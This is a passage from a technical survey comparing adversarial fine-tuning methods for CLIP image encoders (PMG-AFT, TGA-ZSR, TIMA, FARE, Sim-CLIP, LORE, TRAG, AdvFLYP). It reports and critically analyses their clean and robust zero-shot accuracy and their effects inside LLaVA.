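The robust accuracies were measured under a fairly weak attack, PGD-10. Undefended CLIP scored 42.18% against it on CIFAR-10, above TeCoA's 40.82%. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT's average fell to 17.91% but remained above TeCoA's 10.33%.

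Wang and colleagues also tried visual prompts, which add learned pixel patterns and extra input tokens instead of updating the encoder's weights. With TeCoA's loss, average clean accuracy fell to 28.50%, much lower than with full fine-tuning. Adding the two additional loss terms raised it to 36.03%. Training that changes only an encoder's inputs can therefore still greatly reduce its clean accuracy.

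The frozen copy makes training slower. An epoch took 849 seconds with PMG-AFT, 551 with TeCoA and 234 with clean fine-tuning. The developer can discard the copy after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

### Matching outputs or features

PMG-AFT compares class probabilities, whereas ARREST compares representations. Each group tested both options and found its own choice better. For PMG-AFT, Wang and colleagues applied the frozen-model penalty to two layers with several distance measures.

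| What the penalty compares | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, KL divergence | 55.71 | 31.95 |
| Outputs, $L_2$ distance | 48.21 | 27.23 |
| Features, cosine distance | 52.98 | 24.53 |
| Features, $L_2$ distance | 38.32 | 22.90 |

Matching features by $L_2$ distance did worse than TeCoA, which uses no frozen model and scored 46.99% clean and 26.96% robust accuracy. By contrast, Suzuki and colleagues found that matching representations worked better than matching logits on CIFAR-10. Their representation penalty gave 88.52% clean and 50.20% robust accuracy, while a logit penalty gave 87.45% and 49.62%. The logit penalty did not improve clean accuracy over plain adversarial fine-tuning (87.54%).

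The most likely explanation is that the two methods give the frozen model different images. ARREST takes its target features from a clean image, where the frozen network is reliable. PMG-AFT takes them from an attacked image, and an attack can greatly change an undefended encoder's features. Matching all of those features therefore reproduces the whole change, whereas matching class probabilities reproduces only the part that affects the 200 training classes. FARE also penalizes the $L_2$ distance between whole embeddings, but it takes its targets from clean images and keeps much more clean accuracy than TeCoA. The scale of the penalty may also matter, because an $L_2$ distance and a KL divergence can differ so much in size that the same weight makes one dominate the loss and the other negligible.

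These experiments do not show whether the frozen CLIP should receive attacked images. A direct test would replace $p_0(x')$ with $p_0(x)$ in PMG-AFT's loss and leave everything else unchanged.

### How well the gain holds up

Two other groups retrained TeCoA and PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet as baselines for their own methods. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) did so in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, and Ma, Cheng and colleagues did so in *TIMA* (AAAI 2026). All three groups used the ViT-B/32 encoder and tested robustness with PGD at 1/255.

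| Tested by | TeCoA clean (%) | PMG-AFT clean (%) | TeCoA robust (%) | PMG-AFT robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 16 datasets | 46.99 | 55.71 | 26.96 | 31.95 |
| Yu and colleagues, 16 datasets | 45.81 | 46.60 | 28.06 | 32.51 |
| Ma and colleagues, 14 datasets | 53.81 | 56.23 | 28.00 | 29.89 |

PMG-AFT has higher overall clean accuracy than TeCoA in all three tests, but its lead falls from 8.7 points in the original test to 0.8 in one retest and 2.4 in the other. On the scene dataset SUN397, Yu and colleagues measured lower clean accuracy for PMG-AFT (37.42%) than for TeCoA (40.54%), whereas Wang and colleagues had found a gain of more than nine points.

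The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Both retests used 0.0001, twice the rate in the original experiment. Their TeCoA models also reached much higher clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, 63.97% and 76.00% against 48.83% in the original. If training fits the labels that closely, a frozen-model term of the same weight may be too weak to keep the model near its starting point. The gain of 8.7 points therefore seems to show what PMG-AFT can achieve with gentle fine-tuning rather than what it typically achieves.

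### Attention maps as the target (TGA-ZSR)

Yu and colleagues' own method, TGA-ZSR, uses the frozen CLIP to map which parts of an image match its label. The encoder divides the image into patches (a seven-by-seven grid for ViT-B/32), and the method takes the dot product of each patch's features with the text embedding of the correct class. Yu and colleagues found that attacks shift this map. For example, an attack might move the strongest match from an animal's head to the background.

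TGA-ZSR adds two penalties to the loss on labels. The refinement penalty is the distance between the new model's map of the attacked image and the frozen CLIP's map of the clean image. The constraint penalty is the distance between the two models' maps of the clean image. As in ARREST, the frozen model receives only clean images, but the target contains one number per patch instead of a full set of features.

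In Yu and colleagues' tests, TGA-ZSR reached 56.44% clean accuracy and 42.09% robust accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, both about ten points higher than PMG-AFT. FARE kept more clean accuracy (59.85%) but had only 18.25% robust accuracy. The text contributes a good deal to TGA-ZSR's accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced the maps with ones from Grad-CAM, which does not compare patches to text, clean accuracy fell to 45.02% and robust accuracy to 29.47%.

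In the ablation, the refinement penalty, which is meant to improve robustness, raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points. Adding the constraint penalty raised robust accuracy by another 10.3 points and clean accuracy by 6.5 points. The larger gain in robustness is surprising because the constraint penalty uses only clean images.

Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT almost disappears (30.86% against 30.78%), and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is limited. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy drops by less than two points from PGD to AutoAttack, while TGA-ZSR's drops by more than eleven. Much of TGA-ZSR's apparent robustness may therefore come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Yu and colleagues also cut the weight of the constraint penalty from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test, so the 56.44% clean accuracy and the 30.86% robust accuracy come from different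 training settings and should not be read as one model's trade-off.

### Class similarities as the target (TIMA)

TIMA uses the frozen CLIP model to set how strongly the new model must separate one class from another. It also trains the text embeddings, which TeCoA and PMG-AFT leave fixed.

For the image side, let $s$ be cosine similarity, $t_k$ the text embedding of class $k$ and $\hat z$ the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean image. Ma and colleagues subtract an amount $M_k$ from the image's similarity to each class before computing the loss:

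$$M_k = \begin{cases} m\, s(t_y, t_k) & \text{if } s(\hat z, t_k) \ge \eta\, s(\hat z, t_y),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $m = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.95$. The correct class loses the full 0.10, because its text has a similarity of 1 to itself. To compensate, training has to raise the image's similarity to the correct class further above the others.

In the earlier example, the cat photograph had a similarity of 0.960 to "cat", 0.936 to "dog" and −0.352 to "truck". "Dog" passes the threshold of 0.95 × 0.960 = 0.912, and the similarity between the "cat" and "dog" texts is 0.8, so "dog" loses 0.08. "Truck" loses nothing. The loss now treats "cat" as tied with "dog" when "cat" leads by 0.02, and as tied with "truck" when it leads by 0.10. Ma and colleagues describe the margin as larger for more similar classes, but their formula makes it smaller. The smaller margin is arguably more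 sensible, since an image of a cat should stay fairly close to the text for "dog".

On the text side, TIMA pushes the class embeddings apart so that an attack must move an image's embedding further. Spreading them without limit would destroy relationships that CLIP learned, such as the closeness of "cat" and "dog". TIMA therefore computes class probabilities from the frozen encoder's embeddings of clean images twice, once with the original class embeddings and once with the new ones, and uses a KL penalty to keep the two results close.

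After fine-tuning at 1/255, TIMA averaged 59.31% clean accuracy and 32.69% robust accuracy, each about three points higher than PMG-AFT. Ma and colleagues also trained TIMA and TeCoA on clean images only, which makes it possible to separate the accuracy lost to fine-tuning from the accuracy lost to the attacks.

| Average clean accuracy (%) | TeCoA | TIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.76 | 67.76 |
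| After training on clean images | 63.71 | 65.95 |
| After training on attacked images | 53.81 | 59.31 |

TIMA reduces the loss due to fine-tuning from 4.1 to 1.8 points and the additional loss due to the attacks from 9.9 to 6.6 points. Most of the remaining loss is therefore due to the attacks.

The image margin and text adjustment improve clean accuracy more together than separately. On CIFAR-100, the image margin alone raised TeCoA's clean accuracy from 46.00% to 51.87%, and the text adjustment alone left it at 45.92%, but using both raised it to 57.90%. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 43.87% for TeCoA to 46.55% with both.

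TIMA's largest reported advantage is at 8/255, a perturbation budget eight times the one used in training, where it scored 21.65% against PMG-AFT's 5.43%. That comparison is doubtful because, in the same test, the undefended CLIP's accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, rose from 3.95% at 1/255 to 10.10% at 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a thorough attack would be at least as effective at the larger budget. The attack at 8/255 evidently missed many adversarial examples, and it may have missed more for some methods than for others.

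## Matching the original embeddings without labels (FARE)

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), developed by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses only the original encoder's embeddings of clean images as training targets. It can therefore train on any collection of images, without labels or class texts. TeCoA, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and TIMA all train on labelled images and on texts for a fixed list of classes.

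### One term for robustness and preservation

Write $\phi$ for the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ for the frozen original. For an image $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

PGD searches for the perturbed image $z$ whose embedding from the encoder being fine-tuned is furthest from the clean image's original embedding. The weight update then moves the embedding of $z$ closer to that original embedding.

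The budget also allows $z = x$, so the loss can't be smaller than the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of the clean image. A low loss therefore means little drift on clean images. If the loss is $L$, the new embeddings of the clean image and of every allowed perturbation lie within $\sqrt{L}$ of the clean image's original embedding, so no allowed attack can move the new embedding by more than $2\sqrt{L}$.

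The two goals still conflict. Before fine-tuning, the model has no clean drift, but an attack at 4/255 moves its embeddings a mean squared distance of 903.8 from the original clean embeddings. FARE training at 4/255 cuts this distance to 81.9 but makes the clean embeddings drift by 47.6. Training at 2/255 limits clean drift to 32.7, compared with 236.9 for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues measured these distances on 500 ImageNet photographs, so the results show how well FARE preserves embeddings of images similar to its training data.

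The loss has no separate weight for clean images, so developers have to rely on indirect controls such as the training budget and the learning rate. On the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, raising the learning rate tenfold increased robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%. But it lowered average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%, and Schlarmann and colleagues kept the lower rate. The choice of distance mattered little, since summing absolute differences instead of squares gave the same average clean accuracy.

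### Why small drift preserves zero-shot answers

CLIP classifies by cosine similarity, not by distance from an earlier embedding. Theorem 3.1 of Schlarmann and colleagues connects the two. For any image $x$ and any text $t$ with text embedding $\psi(t)$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2.$$

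For the proof, write $u = \phi_0(x)$ and $v = \phi(x)$. Cosine similarity is the dot product of an image direction and a text direction, both of length 1. A change in similarity therefore can't exceed the distance between the two image directions, and that distance satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\| \le \frac{\|u-v\| + \big|\|u\|-\|v\|\big|}{\|u\|} \le \frac{2\,\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

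The middle expression separates the movement of the embedding from the change in its length. Two vectors can't differ in length by more than the distance between them, which gives the factor of 2. Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same bound with $\|v\|$ in the denominator.

The earlier cat photograph shows how small the drift must be for the theorem to guarantee the original answer. Its embedding moved from (0.960, 0.280) to (0.936, 0.352), a distance of about 0.076 between vectors of length 1, so the theorem allows each similarity to change by up to 0.152. The actual changes were smaller. The similarity to "cat" fell by 0.024, while the similarity to "dog" rose by 0.024 and the similarity to "truck" by 0.072. The answer still changed, because "cat" had led "dog" by only 0.024. To guarantee the original answer, the drift must be less than 0.006, so that the largest possible fall for "cat" and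 rise for "dog" add up to less than 0.024.

The bound holds for every text, including names of classes that never appeared in fine-tuning. The proof also works with $\phi(z)$ in place of $\phi(x)$, so a low FARE loss limits how far an attack can change any image-text similarity. But the bound applies to one image at a time, and it doesn't guarantee that an encoder with little drift on ImageNet will have little drift on other datasets.

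### Zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE with the same settings as their TeCoA encoders (ViT-L/14, two epochs on ImageNet, PGD-10), but without labels. They tested robustness with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The table compares the results in percent.

| | Original | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 13 zero-shot datasets | 73.1 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |
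| Same datasets, attacked at 2/255 | 0.0 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 42.3 |
| Same datasets, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 31.9 |
| Clean, ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, FARE loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy while TeCoA loses 13.1, and the two are almost equally robust to attacks of that size. TeCoA does better on ImageNet because it trains on the ImageNet labels.

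Nearly half of FARE's drop in clean accuracy comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy falls from 62.6% to 25.4%. Accuracy on the other 12 datasets falls by an average of 3.3 points, though it rises from 83.3% to 84.8% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs.

FARE is less robust than TeCoA when the attack is stronger than in training. When both are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, FARE scores 20.5% and TeCoA 27.0%. ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255 are about equally robust at that budget, but at 2/255 FARE scores 20.1% and TeCoA 26.6%. A likely reason is that TeCoA's loss keeps pushing the correct class further ahead of the others, while FARE only returns an image's embedding to its original position, even if that position is close to the boundary with another class.

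A developer who expects stronger attacks can train FARE at 4/255 instead. That encoder beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three zero-shot averages, including clean accuracy.

### Inside LLaVA

FARE's loss constrains both the length and the direction of an embedding, while TeCoA's constrains only the direction. Schlarmann and colleagues put the FARE encoders into LLaVA without retraining, as with the TeCoA encoders, and measured performance on unperturbed images.

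| Task | Original | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 98.4 | 102.4 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 77.5 | 71.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Average | 76.2 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

The average is only a rough summary because it mixes percentage accuracies with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions that can exceed 100. The drop in performance also varies by task. With FARE at 2/255, LLaVA loses about 4% of its score on general questions but 14% on questions about text in images, which depend on fine detail.

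FARE also led to fewer hallucinations than TeCoA. The POPE benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object appears in a picture. Some of the absent objects are chosen to be misleading, such as ones that often appear alongside objects in the picture. LLaVA's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.5 with the original encoder. With encoders trained at 2/255, it was 80.8 for FARE and 75.9 for TeCoA. With FARE trained at 4/255, it fell to 76.3.

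In return for these losses, LLaVA becomes much harder to control through an image. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output exact sentences, such as a false warning of a market crash, using attacks of 10,000 steps. At 2/255, the attacks succeeded on every image with the original encoder and on none with FARE. At 4/255, they succeeded in 2% of cases against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and never against the one trained at 4/255. A fair test needed the long attack, because 500 steps at 2/255 succeeded in only 59.3% of cases even against the original encoder.

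The theorem does not explain the results in LLaVA, because FARE's loss, like TeCoA's, does not directly constrain the patch outputs that LLaVA uses. Early experiments with a loss over all the encoder's outputs took more memory and computation without improving the results. Preserving the final embedding evidently preserves much of the patch information too, though no bound guarantees this.

### Why feature distance works here but failed in PMG-AFT

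FARE uses almost the same $L_2$ distance that gave the lowest clean accuracy in PMG-AFT's ablation. The most important difference is the target, which FARE computes from the clean image and PMG-AFT from the attacked one. A copy of the frozen encoder would have no penalty in PMG-AFT but a very high loss in FARE, because attacks move its embeddings far from their clean targets.

FARE's attack also maximizes the distance that training then reduces. An attack on a label loss, like TeCoA's, looks for perturbations that cause misclassification and may miss others that move the embedding further. If PMG-AFT's attack works this way, its feature penalty may not be applied to the largest embedding shifts. That could weaken robustness, but it would not explain such low clean accuracy.

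PMG-AFT's feature penalty also competes with a label loss and a consistency term, whereas FARE's loss has no other terms. An ablation in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* suggests that competition with the label loss isn't the main problem. It combined TeCoA's loss with either feature matching or prediction matching, with targets from clean images in both cases. Feature matching reached 58.69% clean accuracy and prediction matching 54.81%, with similar robust accuracy (34.44% and 34.91%). The ranking from PMG-AFT's ablation therefore reverses when the targets are clean.

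The experiment also scaled all embeddings to length 1, which makes the feature penalty less likely to overwhelm the label loss, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the target. Testing feature matching with attacked-image targets in the same set-up would separate the effect of the target from that of the scaling.

### Training without the frozen encoder (Sim-CLIP)

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) kept FARE's label-free training but replaced its squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that squared distance becomes uninformative in high dimensions and puts too much weight on pixel-level differences, but the pixel objection doesn't apply because FARE compares embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so the two measures differ only in how they treat length.

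A more important change is that the description of Sim-CLIP includes no frozen copy of the original encoder. The current encoder produces both $R_c$, the embedding of the clean image, and $R_p$, the embedding of the attacked one. The loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big],$$

where sg (stop-gradient) means that the optimizer treats a vector as a constant. Hossain and Imteaj added this to prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every image the same embedding and so achieves perfect similarity.

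As written, however, the stop-gradients cannot prevent collapse. The gradient of the plain loss $-\cos(R_p, R_c)$ has one part that passes through $R_p$ and another through $R_c$. Each half of the formula supplies one of these parts, so their sum is half the ordinary gradient, and the stop-gradients don't change the direction of any update. Sim-CLIP more plausibly avoids collapse because it trains briefly from pretrained weights at a low learning rate.

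The loss also does not preserve the match between images and texts. If an encoder rotated all its image embeddings by 90 degrees, the loss would stay the same, but the embeddings would no longer point towards the right texts. Theorem 3.1 does not guarantee the match either, because the loss does not limit the distance from the original encoder.

Hossain and Imteaj nevertheless report a higher clean COCO score for LLaVA with Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 (125.6) than with FARE (123.5) or the original encoder (121.9). Sim-CLIP also beats the original encoder on the other three clean LLaVA tasks. This is surprising for adversarial fine-tuning, and it conflicts with their statement that the original encoder does best on clean inputs.

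Schlarmann and colleagues measured 109.9 for FARE on clean COCO images and 53.6 under attack at 2/255. Hossain and Imteaj report 105.2 under attack at the same budget, so their attack was probably much weaker. They also don't report clean zero-shot accuracy, which would most directly test whether the embeddings still match the texts.

### An explicit limit on clean drift (LORE)

FARE controls clean drift only through its worst-case loss. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that clean accuracy dropped sharply in the first updates, especially at large budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255. This makes sense because the loss early in training comes almost entirely from attacks, and the optimizer can reduce it while letting clean embeddings drift.

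An obvious remedy is to add a second penalty for clean drift, with a fixed weight. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried this and found that it gave up more clean accuracy for a given gain in robustness than their own method. LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) instead sets a limit for each image:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the squared drift may be at most 10% of the original embedding's squared length. To enforce the limit, training adds a variable penalty to FARE's loss:

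$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) + \lambda(x)\Big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big).$$

A small network computes the weight $\lambda(x)$ from the image's original embedding. For each batch, the algorithm builds the attacks, updates the encoder five times and then updates the small network once. The last update raises the weight for images whose drift exceeds the limit and lowers it for images well within the limit. A single weight for all images would control only the average drift.

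Theorem 3.1 implies that, for an image within the limit, the similarities differ from the original ones by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$ this bound is about 0.63, far too loose to protect the cat photograph, where a change of 0.024 was enough. The small network also enforces the limit only approximately. The case for LORE therefore depends on experiments.

The table gives average percent accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in training. The original encoder scores about 64% on clean images.

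| Method and group that trained it | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.0 / 35.6 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 44.7 / 18.2 |
| LORE, Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.5 / 38.7 | 57.0 / 29.6 | 50.2 / 22.5 |
| FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5 / 38.0 | – | 48.6 / 21.9 |

Khodabandeh and colleagues found that LORE had higher clean and robust accuracy than the FARE encoders they compared it with, with the largest gains at 4/255. But their FARE encoders did worse than those of Schlarmann and colleagues. Compared with the Schlarmann encoder at 4/255, LORE's lead shrinks from 5.5 to 1.6 points of clean accuracy and from 4.3 to 0.6 points of robust accuracy. At 1/255, LORE's clean accuracy is no higher than the Schlarmann encoder's.

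The comparison between groups is approximate because they report slightly different ImageNet scores for the original encoder (59.8% and 62.2%). Even so, much of LORE's apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline. The number of updates may also contribute, since Khodabandeh and colleagues gave FARE the same number of epochs and learning rate, but LORE updates the encoder five times per batch.

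The constraint seems to help more at larger budgets. Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without text, and tested it on ImageNet with a fixed classifier. After training at 8/255, the small version reached 55.1% clean accuracy with FARE and 75.1% with LORE. Robust accuracy at that budget was 8.1% with FARE and 13.7% with LORE. The 20-point difference in clean accuracy is harder to attribute to training details, although no other group's FARE results are available for this model.

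### A different constraint for each image (TRAG)

LORE varies the strength of its penalty between images, but both FARE and LORE penalize drift equally in every direction. Moving a cat's embedding towards "dog" can change the answer, while an equal movement that doesn't change its similarity to any relevant text does no harm. Matching class probabilities mainly penalizes drift in directions that affect the answer, but only for the texts on its list.

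*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* proposes a compromise called TRAG. It uses CLIP's frozen text encoder to estimate which directions carry meaning. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, TRAG calculates how the text embedding would move if the numerical inputs for the name's words changed slightly. It penalizes directions with larger movements more heavily. For each training image, TRAG averages these 1,000 patterns, giving more weight to the class names that the original CLIP scores as similar to the clean image.

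The result is a matrix $M_x$ for the image. Let $\Delta$ be the new embedding of the attacked image minus the original embedding of the clean one, after scaling both to length 1. TRAG adds the penalty $\Delta^\top M_x \Delta$ to TeCoA's label loss, with a weight of 15. If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, the penalty would be the squared distance used in FARE, but computed between scaled embeddings.

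Suppose instead that the space had two dimensions and $M_x$ had 1.6 and 0.4 on its diagonal. The penalty for a drift of 0.1 would be 0.016 along the first axis and 0.004 along the second, rather than 0.010 along each. Because the total weight is fixed, protecting one direction more means protecting another less.

When ViT-B/32 was trained on ImageNet at 2/255, clean accuracy over 16 datasets averaged 59.60% for TRAG and 57.09% for FARE. Robust accuracy was 35.09% for TRAG and 29.34% for FARE. Part of the gain in clean accuracy came from ImageNet, where TRAG trains on the labels. On the other 15 datasets, TRAG's lead fell from 2.5 to 1.7 points, and FARE was better on cars, flowers, aircraft and food. At 4/255, TRAG's overall lead in clean accuracy grew to 6.8 points (54.55% against 47.74%).

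The image-specific matrix accounts for only part of the gain at 2/255. Plain feature matching with the label loss, trained in the same way, reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, so the matrix adds 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Using the same matrix for every image gave 58.92% clean accuracy, and assigning the patterns to the wrong class names gave 58.83%. These differences support TRAG's design, but they are small compared with the effect of adding labels and changing the rest of the training.

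TRAG also shows that less drift does not always mean higher accuracy. On images from the 15 zero-shot datasets, the mean squared distance between the scaled new and original clean embeddings was 0.161 for FARE and 0.242 for TRAG, yet TRAG was more accurate. This supports the idea that the direction in which embeddings move matters as well as the distance.

TeCoA left open whether its damage came from changes in embedding length or direction. Neither TeCoA's loss nor TRAG's penalty depends on length, yet in the LLaVA experiments of *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, the clean COCO score was 116.15 with TRAG, 115.67 with FARE and 101.94 with TeCoA. An encoder can evidently keep its captioning ability without an explicit constraint on length, so changes in direction probably caused much of TeCoA's damage.

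Satellite images remain difficult for both LORE and TRAG. With ViT-B/32 at 2/255, clean accuracy on EuroSAT falls from the original encoder's 46.1% to 23.0% with LORE, and from 43.72% to 22.80% with TRAG. Both do better than the FARE encoders trained alongside them (18.4% and 17.59%). But like FARE, they are fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, and their penalties act only on those images.

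## Fine-tuning on captions instead of class labels (AdvFLYP)

Different training data might prevent losses like the one on satellite images. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning CLIP with data and an objective unlike those used in pretraining. CLIP learned from web images that each had their own text, whereas class-label training matches every photograph of a dog to the same prompt. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains CLIP much as it was originally trained, but on attacked images.

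AdvFLYP builds on an idea from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP to labelled datasets with its pretraining loss instead of the usual classification loss. On seven test sets that differed from the training data, accuracy averaged 4.2 points higher than with standard fine-tuning. They could not fully explain the gain. Using the same prompts and updating both encoders, but with a classification loss, did worse than their method. Their method still trains on the labelled images, while AdvFLYP replaces those too.

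### Fine-tuning without attacks

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of the data by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder for ten epochs on clean images only. One run used 100,000 noisy image-text pairs from the web, and the other used 100 labelled images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Test dataset | Original CLIP | Web pairs | ImageNet images |
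|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 datasets | 62.03 | 62.14 | 60.46 |
| Food101 | 83.83 | 83.06 | 77.99 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.13 | 52.94 | 46.61 |
| SUN397 | 58.87 | 60.67 | 59.27 |
| EuroSAT | 38.32 | 34.58 | 35.83 |
| ImageNet (not in the average) | 59.75 | 59.69 | 67.19 |

Fine-tuning on the web pairs raised average accuracy by 0.1 points, which is too little to count as an improvement. But it avoided the 1.6-point loss that came from fine-tuning on ImageNet, including large losses on food and cars. On satellite images, however, accuracy fell further than with ImageNet.

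Fine-tuning without attacks lowers clean accuracy much less than adversarial fine-tuning does. In the same tests, TeCoA trained on the full ImageNet lost 10.7 points. AdvFLYP without its extra penalties lost 7.8, even though clean fine-tuning on web pairs had not lowered accuracy. The training settings differ, so these figures give only a rough estimate of how much of the loss attacks cause, but they suggest that it is most of the loss, even when the data resemble CLIP's pretraining data.

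### How AdvFLYP trains the encoder

CLIP's own training data are not public, so Xing and colleagues randomly sampled one million pairs from LAION-400M, an open collection of web images and their texts. This is slightly fewer images than ImageNet contains. Each training step uses a batch of $N = 256$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $\tau$ be a temperature that scales the similarities. The contrastive loss is

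$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\log p_i + \log q_i}{2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}.$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model matches image $i$ to its own caption among those in the batch, and the second measures how well it matches caption $i$ to its own image.

PGD takes two steps to find perturbations within a budget of 1/255 that raise this loss. Changing one image can also raise the loss for other captions, so PGD optimizes all 256 perturbations together, whereas TeCoA attacks each image separately. The optimizer then updates the image encoder to match the attacked images to their captions, while the text encoder stays frozen.

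The batch replaces TeCoA's fixed list of classes. Suppose the cat photograph from the earlier example is in a batch with a photograph of a truck, and the captions have the same embeddings as the class texts. Moving the cat image's embedding towards "dog" then barely affects the loss. If the batch also contains a photograph of a dog, the same movement raises the cat image's part of the loss (the negative of the first logarithm) from about 0.09 to 2.49.

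This makes batch size important. Xing and colleagues found that batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, while batches of 512 or 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. They suggest that a larger joint attack is harder to optimize and so produces weaker adversarial examples.

The full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties that use a frozen copy of CLIP. The prediction penalty contains the same two KL divergences as PMG-AFT, with the captions in the batch instead of class names. The feature penalty compares embeddings directly. If $\bar\phi$ and $\bar\phi_0$ are the new and original encoders with their outputs scaled to length 1, the penalty for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

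$$\|\bar\phi(x')-\bar\phi_0(x')\|_2 + \|\bar\phi(x')-\bar\phi(x)\|_2.$$

As in PMG-AFT, neither penalty compares the new and frozen encoders on clean images.

### Results and the effect of the penalties

Xing and colleagues added the same penalties to TeCoA trained on ImageNet. Each cell below gives average clean accuracy over the 14 datasets, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Added penalties | ImageNet labels (TeCoA) | Web captions (AdvFLYP) |
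|---|---|---|
| None | 51.35 / 32.17 | 54.27 / 34.94 |
| Prediction | 54.25 / 33.89 | 53.86 / 37.40 |
| Feature | 52.31 / 32.94 | 57.50 / 35.01 |
| Both | 54.22 / 33.88 | 55.84 / 37.74 |

Fine-tuning on web captions without penalties improves clean accuracy by 2.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.8. The gain in clean accuracy is largest on datasets where fine-tuning on ImageNet images lowered accuracy even without attacks. AdvFLYP scores 44.98% on Cars and 64.72% on Food101, compared with 34.12% and 55.79% for TeCoA. It scores lower than TeCoA on EuroSAT (23.79% against 26.97%).

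AdvFLYP's benefit for clean accuracy depends on the penalties. Without penalties, its clean accuracy is the same as that of PMG-AFT, which is TeCoA with the prediction penalty. With the feature penalty, it is 5.2 points higher than PMG-AFT's. The feature penalty alone is therefore the better choice when clean accuracy matters most, although adding the prediction penalty raises robust accuracy by 2.7 points.

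Xing and colleagues think the feature penalty helps because web data is noisy, arguing that attacks against captions distort embeddings more than attacks against class labels do. This explanation remains untested because they measured how far attacks rotated the embeddings of the original CLIP and AdvFLYP, but not those of TeCoA.

The feature results also help explain why an $L_2$ feature penalty failed in PMG-AFT's ablation. The frozen encoder receives attacked images here too, yet adding the penalty to TeCoA raises clean accuracy by one point. The main difference may be that the embeddings now have length 1, as in TRAG's ablation. The training data and the exact form of the distance may also matter.

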